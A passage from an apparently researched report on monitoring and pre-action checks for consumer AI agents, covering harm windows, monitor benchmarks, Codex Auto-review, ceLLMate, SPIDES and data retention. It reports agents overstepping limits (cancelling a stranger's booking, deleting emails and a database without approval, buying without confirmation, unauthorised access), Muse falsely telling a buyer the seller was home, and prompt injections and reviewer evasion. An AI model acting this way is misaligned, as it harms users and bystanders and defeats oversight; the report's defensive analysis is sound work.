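Late detection is less of a problem with chatbots, because a bad answer usually does no damage until someone acts on it. By the time anyone notices a problem with an agent, it may already have sent an email, made a payment or given away a password. The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) points out that people can ignore a poor recommendation, whereas an assistant that misunderstands them could disclose sensitive information before they notice. Detection can still come too late with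 a chatbot, since a provider can't take back instructions for a weapon once a user has read them.

### Who can undo an action

In its rules for Operator, OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the harm. The table applies the same idea to some common agent actions.

| Action | Who can undo it | Usual time limit | What remains afterwards |
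|---|---|---|---|
| Putting an item in a basket | The user | Until checkout | Nothing |
| Placing an order | The shop, if the user asks | Until the goods ship | Perhaps the cost of a return |
| Paying by card | The bank, if it accepts the user's dispute | Weeks or months | Lost time, and money the user can't spend until the bank decides |
| Sending an email | The sender, if the email service briefly holds messages | Seconds | Whatever the recipient has read |
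| Leaking a password | The user, by changing it and ending open sessions | None, but each hour gives an intruder more time | Whatever an intruder has copied or changed |
| Disclosing an address or a bank statement | Nobody | None | The recipient's knowledge or copy |

A monitor that takes an hour to flag a problem is fast enough for a payment the user can dispute, but far too slow to stop an email. Catching a leaked password quickly limits the damage because the user can change it and lock the intruder out, but the intruder still has any files they have already copied.

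Reversing an action may also depend on someone else's website. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* describes an Australian man who used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to book a gym class. He was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. According to messages quoted in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the agent found that the booking system let anyone cancel other people's reservations. It tested this by removing the person at the top of the list. When the man asked it to undo the change, it replied that it couldn't add the person back. The victim was a stranger who had never used the agent, so a warning to the user would not have reached the victim.

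Once Meta's Muse AI agent had given a seller's home address to a buyer, nobody could take the disclosure back. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the agent shared the address and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the Guardian's original report. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and had entered his address as the pickup location. Muse agreed a price with a buyer and sent him the address. The buyer arrived several hours later with his wife and daughter, and Muse told him "yep I'm here!" although Robb was out. The buyer gave up after 20 minutes, and Robb did not message him personally until 24 hours later.

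Robb says he never allowed Muse to give buyers the address and received no notice of the sale or the meeting. Meta's David Singleton said the company's investigations of similar complaints had repeatedly found that Muse followed users' direct instructions, according to 凤凰网's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026). Sellers normally tell buyers where to collect an item, so a monitor that compared Muse's message with its task might well have classified it as harmless. The false claim that Robb was at home was a clearer warning sign, but by then the buyer was outside the building. Turning Muse off at that point would have prevented further messages, but the buyer, who only wanted a keyboard, would still have had the address.

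### Mistakes in 100 ordinary tasks

OpenAI's 100-task test of Operator without its safeguards gives a rough idea of how often an agent's errors are hard to reverse. Operator made 13 harmful errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe.

Most of those five errors could have been fixed if someone had noticed in time. Only the email to the wrong recipient was beyond repair almost immediately. The user could have corrected the misdated medication reminder before it caused a missed or extra dose, and could perhaps have changed the wrong food order until the kitchen started on it. The email labels that Operator removed in bulk would have been easy to restore with a record of which messages had them, but very tedious to restore without one.

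The "few minutes" for the eight easier errors also start only once the user has found the error. A user who watches the agent may notice it immediately, but one who gives a Dot a standing assignment may not look for days.

None of the 13 errors involved instructions planted on a page or a harmful request, so the split of eight to five is a poor guide to deliberate harm. An attacker who wants money or data has good reason to choose actions that the victim can't reverse. With only 100 tasks, five serious errors are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and the model dates from January 2025. OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator ask the user before taking irreversible actions, which doesn't depend on anyone finding the error later.

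### What happens before the agent stops

A simple estimate relates the damage to the delay:

harmful actions completed = actions per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to stop).

Suppose a hijacked agent sends six fraudulent emails a minute. If the provider takes 25 minutes to detect the problem and another five to stop the agent, the agent will have sent 180 emails. It would send only six if the provider could detect the problem and stop the agent within one minute.

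The result is worse when a monitor waits for the task to end. OpenAI reviews its own staff's coding sessions within 30 minutes of their end. Suppose a provider monitored consumer agents the same way, and the agent in this example worked for an hour after its first fraudulent email. The agent would send 360 emails and stop on its own before the review started.

Detection can also take far longer than half an hour. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during the company's own tests. One incident had gone unnoticed for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). The tests were not consumer tasks, but the incidents suggest that even a company with strong reasons to watch its models can miss something serious for a long time. Criminal campaigns have also run for weeks before a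 provider ended them.

Stopping an agent can be slow even when its user notices the problem at once. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main email inbox. She had told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. TechBriefly (2026) reported that the agent had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox. On her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails without asking. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote on X (quoted in Fortune, 2026). She had to run to the computer where the agent was working.

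Most of the delay in Yue's case came from the second term of the estimate, the minutes it takes to stop the agent. A provider that runs an agent on its own servers can shorten that time by putting a stop button on every device the user owns, and its staff can stop the agent too. Email services usually keep deleted messages for a while, so a user can often restore them. If an agent had instead forwarded 200 private emails to a stranger, stopping it would have protected only the emails it had not yet sent.

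The estimate assumes that the agent works at a steady rate and that each action does similar damage. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer interviewed by TechTarget, warned that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation by continuing to act on it. A later action may therefore do more damage than the first.

When one action does all the harm, even a perfect monitor is too late unless it can stop that action before it takes effect. ICAEW, the British accountancy body, describes a company founder who was monitoring his coding agent when it deleted the company's data but could do nothing about it. According to Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, the agent erased the production database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud service.

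### The harm window

Whether a flag comes in time depends on where in the trace it falls. Most earlier evaluations of monitors tested only whether they could tell if a trace should be blocked. The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues also measured where in the trace the flag fell.

The benchmark has about 6,200 traces. They include 1,165 multi-step tasks, half of which are decomposition attacks, and 582 versions of the attacks with harmless requests mixed in. Another 1,644 traces are copies of the attacks in which the agent refuses partway through. The remaining 2,828 involve prompt injection. The agent obeys the planted instruction in 1,881 of these and ignores it in 947. The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups, of which 14 used general language models given instructions and three used guard models.

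For each harmful trace, the researchers marked a harm window. It opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when the agent takes the action that completes the harmful goal. They placed both ends on the agent's actions because an attacker's message does no harm until the agent follows it. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within the window.

Their main example is a phishing attack in which a user has the agent trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords. The trace has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71.

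| Message | What the agent does | Timing of a first flag here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says it will look up the company's employee portal | Early |
| 14 | Drafts an email that appears to come from the IT department | Early |
| 22 | Opens an email account for sending it | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email to employees | In the window |
| 32 | Sends the emails | In the window |
| 41–44 | Collects the replies and saves the passwords to a file | In the window |
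| 51 | Logs in to the portal as an employee | In the window |
| 67 | Commits to sending financial data to the attacker | In the window |
| 68 | Sends the data | In the window |
| 71 | Reports that the task is complete | Late |

The benchmark gives a flag at message 25, which could prevent all the harm to the employees, the same credit as a flag at message 67, when the agent has already collected their passwords and entered the company's systems. Stopping the agent at message 67 would still keep the financial data from the attacker. A flag at message 14 could prevent the whole attack, but it gets no credit because, the researchers argue, very early flags interrupt agents that haven't yet done anything harmful. The benchmark measures how accurately a monitor locates harm, which isn't quite the same as how much harm it prevents.

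The window for this attack is 44 messages, compared with a median of 10 for decomposition attacks and two for prompt injections. The window for an injection is never more than three messages, because a hijacked agent typically says what it will do and then does it in the next message. The benchmark has no clock times, but if each message took five seconds, the median window would last about 50 seconds for a decomposition attack and 10 seconds for an injection. No human reviewer could receive, read and act on an alert in 10 seconds, but an automated monitor could if the agent waited for its result.

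### Judging actions instead of content

The monitors also differ in what they rate. A content-based monitor rates how malicious the whole conversation seems, including the user's requests and any text the tools return. An action-based monitor may read the same conversation, but it rates only what the agent is doing at that point.

Pramod and colleagues compared them by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful trace scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if two harmful traces score 9 and 6 and two harmless ones score 7 and 2, the harmful trace scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

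The two kinds of monitor detected decomposition attacks about equally well. The content-based sequential monitor reached an AUC of 0.96, and the version that rated only the agent's latest action reached 0.95. On prompt injections, the action-based version reached 0.99, while the content-based one, which also reacted to instructions that the agent ignored, reached only 0.52, little better than guessing.

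A closer comparison supports the same explanation. The researchers added the agent's messages to the input of a simple content-based monitor and asked it to judge the latest one. Its AUC on injections rose from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma as the monitor, and from 0.62 to 0.99 with Qwen3.6 27B, another open model. Guard models also did poorly on injections, with the best reaching an AUC of 0.80. They compare a transcript with categories of harmful content, none of which covers an agent that obeys an instruction its user never gave.

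Model size also mattered more for injections. When models from the open Qwen3.5 family served as action-based monitors, the version with 27 billion parameters flagged 94% of hijacked agents within the harm window, but the version with 2 billion flagged only 26%. A provider that needs a verdict within seconds may prefer a small, fast model, but the smallest one here would have flagged most hijacked agents too late to prevent harm, or not at all.

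### Early and late flags

AUC doesn't depend on when a monitor raises a flag, because it uses the highest score in the trace. A provider could run an excellent monitor only after each task ended and report the same AUC as a provider that ran it live, even though every flag would come after the harm.

Pramod and colleagues therefore also recorded where each monitor first raised a flag. The table shows their results for decomposition attacks, with Gemma as the monitor. They had set each threshold beforehand on separate harmless tasks, aiming for a false-positive rate of 10%.

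| Monitor | In the window | Early | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out suspicious quotations, then scores those alone | 38% | 52% | 2% | 8% |
| Reads only the agent's current message | 33% | 44% | 1% | 22% |
| Reads the whole conversation and rates the latest action | 21% | 74% | 1% | 4% |
| Reads the whole conversation and rates its overall intent | 4% | 89% | 1% | 6% |

Choosing the best threshold after seeing the results raised the top figure to only 50% of attacks. For prompt injections, by contrast, the monitor that rated the latest action flagged 94% of hijacked agents in the window, another 5% early and the remaining 1% late.

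These monitors scored messages as they arrived, and across all the set-ups with published timing results, at most 3% of decomposition attacks received a late first flag. This is good evidence that a live monitor can often flag an attack before the harm is complete, but it does not show that a review begun after the task ends would be in time.

Most of the early flags were reasonable. Of the 21 the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation for the attack, such as drafting the phishing email or searching for a target's login details. Another two were on steps that were already harmful, so the official start of the window was slightly too late. Only one was on harmless content. The monitor that rated overall intent also tended to flag the user's request just before the agent agreed to it, which missed the window by one message.

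But early flags can be unnecessary, because some agents would have stopped anyway. Across the 1,644 refusal traces, action-based monitors running on most models had already flagged 28% to 48% by the time the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pausing these tasks would prevent no harm, and reviewers would spend time on each alert. The content-based sequential monitor did even worse. With most models, it rated the refusal itself as highly suspicious, apparently because naming a suspected fraud makes the conversation look more fraudulent.

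The traces are partly simulated, so the exact percentages may not hold for real agents. Gemma wrote the decomposition traces and the later part of the injection traces, which begin with recorded runs from an older benchmark. It was given the attacker's goal, so its text may contain clues that real traces lack.

The start of a decomposition window is also a matter of judgment. Claude Opus 5 marked the first harmful commitment in each of those traces. GPT-5.6 Sol independently marked 40 of them and chose the same message in 27. This uncertainty affects the timing results more than the AUC figures because many of the flags fell shortly before the window.

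### What late review can still achieve

Some harms, such as the 480 fake reviews, become visible only after many actions have taken effect. Checking every review before the agent posted it would delay all of them and catch few fakes. Finding the operation afterward doesn't undo the harm already done, but it can prevent more fake reviews and lets the provider tell the marketplace which existing ones to remove.

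Late review also gives the provider time to look for an innocent explanation before banning anyone, whereas a live monitor has to decide within seconds, often without knowing how the task will turn out. The provider can then use the confirmed cases to train and test its live monitors, which may help them flag similar activity in other users' accounts in time to stop it.

Detecting an attack after the fact can still help its victims. Suppose an attacker uses planted text to steal 100 passwords and then breaks into ten accounts a day. If the provider discovers the theft after three days and the users change their passwords immediately, 70 accounts are safe. If the attacker breaks into all 100 accounts in the first hour, the warning comes too late to prevent any break-ins, but users can still end the attacker's access and check for fraudulent payments.

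In the phishing example, a reviewer who reads the trace after message 71 cannot recover the financial data. The company could still close the compromised account and warn its employees, but the provider would have to contact the company directly, because the user is the attacker.

### Undo features and spending limits

Undo features extend the time in which late detection can help. Gmail, for example, can hold a sent message for up to 30 seconds so that the sender can cancel it. With that hold, only the last three of the 180 fraudulent emails could still be cancelled. A 30-minute hold would allow all of them to be cancelled, but it would also delay every harmless email, and a login code that arrives half an hour late may have expired.

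Longer undo periods are easier to provide when an action affects only the user's own data. An email service can keep deleted messages for weeks, and an agent's harness could save a list of email labels before the agent changes them in bulk, which would have made Operator's two label mistakes easy to reverse. A user who discovers a problem on Friday can then still undo a change the agent made on Monday. Undoing a change helps less once someone else has relied on it, for example by missing an appointment that the agent deleted from a shared calendar.

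A spending limit caps the loss however long detection takes, even if every monitor fails and the user notices nothing. If a hijacked agent buys a $20 gift card every minute for 30 minutes, it spends $600. A $100 limit stops it after five cards.

Small purchases still get through. In 2025, a Washington Post columnist asked Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen and had them delivered without asking for approval, all in under 10 minutes, according to The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). The order cost $31.43. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguard had failed and promised improvements, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. A spending limit low enough to stop this order would also have stopped most ordinary grocery orders.

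A limit on the user's card also doesn't cover payments from other sources. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026) describes a customer who only wanted an agent to suggest a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent ordered one, paid for it from the earlier refund and skipped the usual confirmation step.

Limits can be more specific if the retailer enforces them. A proposal in Fortune (2026) would have the retailer check each purchase against a signed record of what the user authorised. If the user had authorised only a price comparison, the retailer would refuse any order, even if the agent had access to the user's account. The limit would still apply if another agent took over part of the task. Such a rule could have stopped both the egg and swimsuit purchases, but only at participating retailers.

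None of these limits would have helped in the other case InternetUA describes, in which an agent confused the names of two chats and posted an entrepreneur's bank statement, with all his spending, in his company's general Slack channel. The post cost no money, and colleagues who had already read it would still know what it said after it was deleted.

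## Checks made before an action takes effect

If an agent posts a bank statement and colleagues read it, nobody can undo the disclosure, so the only full protection is to stop the agent before it posts. A provider can leave the decision whether to stop it to the user, to a second AI model, or to fixed rules that ordinary software enforces.

### Asking the user

OpenAI gives two examples of Operator asking for confirmation before acting. In one, a user tells Operator to send an email requesting a password reset. Operator drafts it, names the recipient and asks whether to send it. In the other, the user asks Operator to delete every email under a Gmail label for GitHub notifications. Operator selects the emails and again asks before deleting them.

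Although the user has just asked for the action, the second confirmation lets them check whether Operator selected the right label. Users also know things they never typed, such as which of two colleagues called Anna they meant.

OpenAI tested whether Operator asks for confirmation before risky actions, using 607 tasks that covered 20 categories of such actions. On average, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. If its omissions were independent, it would miss at least one confirmation in about 22% of tasks with three risky actions (1 − 0.92^3).

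OpenAI also estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90%. That seems optimistic. A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the action triggers a request and the user notices the mistake. With 92% of mistaken actions triggering a request, users would have to notice about 98% of those mistakes to reach a 90% reduction. If they noticed half, the reduction would be 46%.

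A bigger weakness is that Operator itself decided when to ask for approval, so a mistaken or hijacked model could fail to ask. Operator bought eggs for the Washington Post columnist without asking, and Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted her emails although she had told it to wait for approval. An approval rule is more reliable when the harness enforces it by holding the action until the user answers.

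Watch mode paused Operator on sensitive sites whenever the user was away, without relying on Operator's judgment. It covered the one prompt injection that OpenAI's reviewers had found truly concerning. But watch mode only checked that someone was there, and a user who was active on the page could still miss a wrong recipient.

OpenAI intended Operator to refuse some tasks rather than ask the user to approve them. These included stock trades, banking transactions and other high-stakes decisions. Operator refused 94% of such tasks in a computer-generated test set.

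### Requests that people stop reading

In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article from the coding-tool company Cursor, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. OpenAI saw similar problems with its coding agent, Codex. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks internet access. In the default mode, it has to ask the user before doing anything outside those limits.

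*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways users respond to restrictions on agents. Some turn the restrictions off. Others grant very broad standing permissions. In OpenAI's internal traffic, for example, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can start almost any program. Still others approve commands they don't fully understand, because they lack the expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

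The rarity of bad requests helps explain this. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative example of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. An automated reviewer rejected seven of those 720. If its verdicts were right, a person who approved all 720 without reading them would have been correct 99% of the time.

Both companies present automatic review as the remedy. This evidence comes from programmers, so it doesn't show how often shoppers approve wrong orders. Shoppers may catch more mistakes than programmers do, at least for the first few requests of the day, because a price and a delivery address are easier to check than a line of code.

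### Approvals when the user is away

Waiting for approval also slows the agent down. Fox News' *OpenAI chief urges US to maintain 'lead' in AI developments* reported that complex tasks could take ChatGPT agent minutes or hours because it needed confirmation before sensitive actions. OpenAI has since withdrawn that product, and its *ChatGPT agent* help page directs users to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks. An always-on agent that asks for approval at midnight may have to wait until morning for an answer.

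Dots reduce the number of requests by separating research from action. When the user isn't working with a Dot, it searches the connected apps with read-only tools. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) describes an early tester whose Dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. The Dot prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved.

The tester had only one decision to make, but it was about a task he hadn't started. To check it properly, he would have needed to confirm the amount, the recipient, and that he hadn't already sent an invoice. Read-only tools also don't stop planted text from influencing what a Dot proposes later.

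Users can make some decisions in advance. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set their preferences for how a Dot acts. A user might want a Dot to accept meetings with colleagues freely but ask before making any payment. These rules avoid repeated approval requests, but a broad permission, like the one for "python" commands, approves actions the user never considered.

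### A second model that reviews the action

OpenAI also runs a separate check before Dots act, and *Introducing dots* presents action review and approvals as part of keeping the user in control. OpenAI has published detailed results for Auto-review, a related system it released for Codex in April 2026. Codex does different work from a consumer agent, so these results are only a rough guide to what such a check can achieve for Dots.

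When Codex needs to go beyond its sandbox, Auto-review sends the request to a second model instead of to the user. The sandbox blocks the action until that model responds, so Codex can't skip the review. Actions that trigger a review include opening a new website in the browser, connecting to a blocked network address and editing files outside the permitted folders.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide, the reviewer receives the exact action and a compact transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, Codex's updates, and relevant tool calls and results. It does not receive Codex's private reasoning. The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action, then approves or denies it and gives a reason.

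Trębacz and colleagues say they use a separate model as the reviewer because Codex's goal of finishing the task creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead.

After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative more than half the time. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the current turn. The user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer can still refuse the retry if the policy doesn't allow an override.

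The table shows the main results, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests from real internal use | 99.1% approved |
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers or irreversible operations | 90.3% denied |
| Prompt injections aimed at running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% denied |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a set of complete traces | At least one action denied in 96.1% |

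Including injections that aimed to delete or tamper with data lowers the 99.3% figure to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed the missed actions because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. The overeager actions and prompt injections were synthetic because OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous cases.

Needless denials are likely to outnumber correct ones. For example, if one reviewed action in 1,000 were harmful, and the reviewer denied 90% of harmful actions and 0.9% of harmless ones, only about one denial in 11 would be correct. This is tolerable because Codex can often find another way to proceed after a denial without interrupting the user. With the reviewer, sessions stopped for human approval about 1/200 as often as in manual mode.

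Human and automated red-teaming also found cases where attackers could mislead the reviewer into approving a command. The transcript provides context for the action, but the tool results in it may contain an attacker's text.

Google took a different approach in the security architecture it announced for its Chrome agent in December 2025. A separate Gemini-based model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered page content, so text planted on a page can't reach it directly. But it also has less context, so it might approve a shoe order that fits the user's request without seeing a notice on the page that the sale is final.

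Anthropic's action classifier for Claude in Chrome also compares actions with the user's request. Anthropic's published attack rates of 0% to 0.3% are for the classifier, the page-reading monitor and the model combined. None of these companies has published a figure showing how much protection its reviewer adds to a consumer browsing agent.

Deciding what to review is easier for Codex than for a browsing agent. In the example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. OpenAI also combines sandboxing with Auto-review for persistent agents it runs internally. A browsing agent, however, does most of its useful work on other people's websites, where the same kind of click might open a menu or place an order.

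### Limits on what the browser may send

A fixed rule about clicks would be hard to write. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that allows an agent to click only at certain coordinates, which would be useless because what lies there depends on the website, its current state and the screen's resolution.

The ceLLMate system checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. To place an order or delete an email, the browser has to send the website a request, whichever button the agent clicked. A browser extension intercepts that request and applies the rules before the browser sends it.

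To let the extension interpret each message, Meng and colleagues propose that websites publish an "agent sitemap", a list that matches the site's messages with actions such as checking out or posting a comment. Website developers or other trusted parties also write rule templates. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the templates that fit and fills in details such as a spending limit.

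A shop page in *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what these checks protect against. The page offers a product called Aurora Buds for £79 and displays the last four digits of the user's saved card. Its latest review contains a planted instruction to email an attacker. Suppose the user asks an agent to buy the product for no more than £100.

With ceLLMate, the language model might select a rule that allows a checkout at this shop up to £100, but no rule that allows sending email. If the planted review fools the agent into trying to send the email, the extension blocks it. The wording of the attack doesn't affect the block, because the extension doesn't read the review.

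If the review instead persuades the agent to buy a useless accessory for £95, the extension lets the order through unless the rule also specifies the product. The extension checks whether a message is allowed, but doesn't track whether untrusted text influenced the agent's decision to send it.

Meng and colleagues report that their rules blocked the attacks in WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents, and increased running time by 7.25% to 15%. In a separate test, leading language models selected and filled in the rules with an overall accuracy above 94%. A wrong rule can block the user's task or permit an action the user didn't want.

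Another limitation of WASP, as Zverev and colleagues point out, is that each of its harmless tasks stays on one website. Real tasks often involve moving data between sites, such as copying laptop specifications from several shops into a notes app. A system could block all such transfers without lowering its WASP score.

### Limits on where data may flow

Unlike ceLLMate, SPIDES tracks what may have influenced the agent. It relies on websites to label the parts of their pages. In the example, the shop marks the product name and price as trusted, the review as untrusted, and the card details as readable only by the user and the shop.

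Before the page reaches the agent's model, SPIDES replaces the review and the card details with placeholders, so the model never receives the attacker's instruction. The model can still read the name and price and press the order button, which is all this purchase requires.

Suppose the user wants to buy the product only if the latest review is good. The agent can ask an isolated model, which has no tools, to read the review. SPIDES hides the answer behind another placeholder, because the review could have manipulated that model too. The agent has to see the answer to base the purchase on it, and from then on SPIDES treats the agent as possibly under the attacker's influence. The agent then needs the user's approval to place the order or to send the card details to any site other than the shop.

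SPIDES can't recognise fake reviews like those Zendel and colleagues used, but it gives some protection by making the user approve a purchase that such a review may have influenced. A user who trusts the recommendation may still approve the purchase.

To test the system, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed network of 28 websites with 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks. Of the harmless tasks, 22 require moving information between sites. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, against an unusually powerful attacker who could choose a model's output whenever untrusted content reached that model. The result therefore doesn't depend on how well a model resists planted text.

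No attack succeeded against SPIDES. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, an earlier system that asks for approval when data moves from one site to another but doesn't control what happens within a site. Between 4.6% and 6.8% succeeded against UCM, which hides untrusted text but lets the agent use short answers drawn from it.

SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the harmless tasks, depending on the model. With three of the five models, SOPGuard or an agent with no added protection completed more tasks than SPIDES. SPIDES did best with the other two, partly because some tasks included login details or phishing messages, which triggered the safety classifiers for Claude Opus 5.5 and Opus 5. Hiding this material from the main model avoided some of the refusals.

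The security result depends on a simulated user who could always tell a safe request from an unsafe one. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, so someone who gave the agent ten such tasks a day would receive about 18 requests. If that person approved them without reading, an attack that SPIDES had correctly stopped could go ahead. But SPIDES uses approvals efficiently. When Zverev and colleagues made SOPGuard and UCM request approval often enough to offer the same protection, SPIDES completed more tasks than either with every model, as long as the limit was eight approvals or fewer.

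The labels must also be correct. A shop that marked customer reviews as trusted would expose the agent to any attack in them. Labels can be too coarse as well, because SPIDES can't always distinguish different recipients on the same website.

Getting websites to adopt them may be the largest obstacle for both systems. Meng and colleagues argue that websites already publish similar files and want to protect their users, and Zverev and colleagues compare their labels to the accessibility information that sites provide. Some shops will probably agree, but a shop that wants to keep other companies' agents out, as Amazon does, has little reason to do extra work for them. SPIDES works with text outlines of pages and always blocks unrestricted scripts, so it would not suit an agent that relies on screenshots or writes its own code to control the browser.

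### Delay, interruptions and coverage

The figures below come from different agents and tests, so they show the kinds of cost involved and can't rank the checks.

| Check | Delay | Needless interruptions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's confirmations | Until the user answers | Likely at most risky actions, since few are mistakes | Asked in 92% of the cases that needed it |
| Codex's Auto-review | One model review per request | 0.9% of real requests denied, often without stopping the user | Denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of the main injection types |
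| ceLLMate | 7.25% to 15% more running time | Possible when the selected rule is too strict | Messages to sites with an agent sitemap |
| SPIDES | Includes waiting for the user's approvals | Some of the 1.84 approvals per completed task | Every attack in its test, given correct labels and a perfect user |

The checks work best together, with the user as the last check. In the Codex example, the sandbox handled 9,280 of the 10,000 actions and the reviewer approved another 713. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven the reviewer denied, so the user had to consider only three. Without the reviewer, the user would have received 720 requests and been much less likely to read them.

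A browsing agent could use the same order. Fixed rules would first block messages that the task never requires, a reviewer would then examine the remaining consequential actions, and the user would decide the doubtful cases. For an irreversible action such as sending a bank statement, the provider might require the user's approval even when the reviewer has no objection, because the delay is small compared with the possible harm.

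These checks help most when they fail for different reasons, as with the staged review of alerts. A planted notice that fools both the agent and the reviewer may also fool the user through the agent's summary. ceLLMate's extension and Chrome's critic are useful partly because they don't read the page.

### Harm that passes every check

These checks mainly protect users from attackers and from the agent's mistakes, and do much less to prevent misuse by the users themselves. The man who sells fake reviews would approve each review if asked. A reviewer that compared the action with his request would find that they match. Auto-review is designed to approve some risky actions when the user explicitly requests them. With ceLLMate, his request would lead to a rule that allows the agent to post reviews. SPIDES treats the user as trusted.

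A provider can have the reviewer enforce the provider's usage rules as well as the user's wishes. That could stop an order for regulated chemicals, because the action itself is suspicious. It would not help with the two password resets, because the reviewer can't find out whether the account's owner agreed.

Checking each action separately also wouldn't reveal a harmful pattern made up of acceptable actions. In the invoice fraud, each step could pass its own check. To catch the pattern, the reviewer would also have to work as a sequential monitor, and it would then raise the same false alarms as one.

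A limit that applies across tasks could reduce the number of fake reviews. For example, the harness could pause an account after its tenth product review in a month and ask for evidence that the user had bought the products. The seller's 12 accounts could then post 120 reviews instead of 480. The provider would have to keep a count of every user's reviews to enforce the limit, and it would need to link the accounts to stop the seller sooner.

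## What monitoring records about users and what the law allows

A provider can enforce a monthly limit on product reviews with one number per account. But its staff may need the whole trace to find out whether a web page hijacked an agent or whether a banned user deserved the ban. The trace can reveal a great deal about the user and about people who have never used the agent.

### What an agent's trace contains

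A chat log mostly contains what the user chose to type or upload. An agent's trace also contains whatever the agent came across during the task, which can include:

- screenshots of accounts the user has logged in to
- other people's messages
- home and delivery addresses
- payment pages, with order totals and part of a card number
- pages the agent opened that the user never mentioned

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that everything visible in a tab where Claude is working goes into its screenshots and becomes part of the conversation. Claude also takes screenshots of the active tab when the user opens the side panel, so it can record a page before the user asks for anything.

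Suppose a woman asks an agent to sort her inbox into bills, urgent messages and everything else. A chat log would contain one sentence from her and a short reply, but the trace might contain 50 emails from 30 people. Her sister writes about the results of a biopsy, her landlord sends his bank details, and a colleague complains about their manager. A pharmacy confirms an order to her home address. The provider now has a record of the sister's health and of an accusation against the manager. Neither of them chose to use the agent, and the manager wasn't part of the correspondence.

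Removing all this takes several steps. If she used ChatGPT and later disconnects her email account, OpenAI can't fetch new messages, but the emails the agent used stay stored until she deletes the conversation. According to OpenAI, she has to separately delete files and memories that ChatGPT saved from them. Her sister has no controls for deleting any of it and probably doesn't know the record exists.

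Providers keep some of the most sensitive data out of the trace. ChatGPT agent took no screenshots while the user controlled its browser, for example to type a password. In OpenAI's current cloud browser, the model can't see login details users enter in a secure form, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. These measures protect the password but not the contents of the account, which the agent has to read to do its job.

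### How long providers keep traces

Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI’s Operator saves deleted data months longer than ChatGPT* (2025) reported in January that OpenAI could keep chats, browsing history and screenshots from Operator, its first browsing agent, for up to 90 days after the user deleted them, compared with 30 days for deleted ChatGPT chats. Best of AI's *OpenAI says it may store deleted Operator data* (2025), a summary of TechCrunch's story, gives abuse monitoring as the reason.

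The same 90-day limit later applied to ChatGPT agent. *ChatGPT Data Privacy*, a guide from the AI consultancy DataNorth, also lists 90 days for the cloud browser. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a shorter limit for ordinary conversations on its consumer plans but a long one for flagged material.

| Agent | What the provider stores | Removal after the user deletes it | Flagged material | Training |
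|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | Chats, browsing history and screenshots | Within 90 days | Longer if needed for security or legal reasons | On by default for personal accounts |
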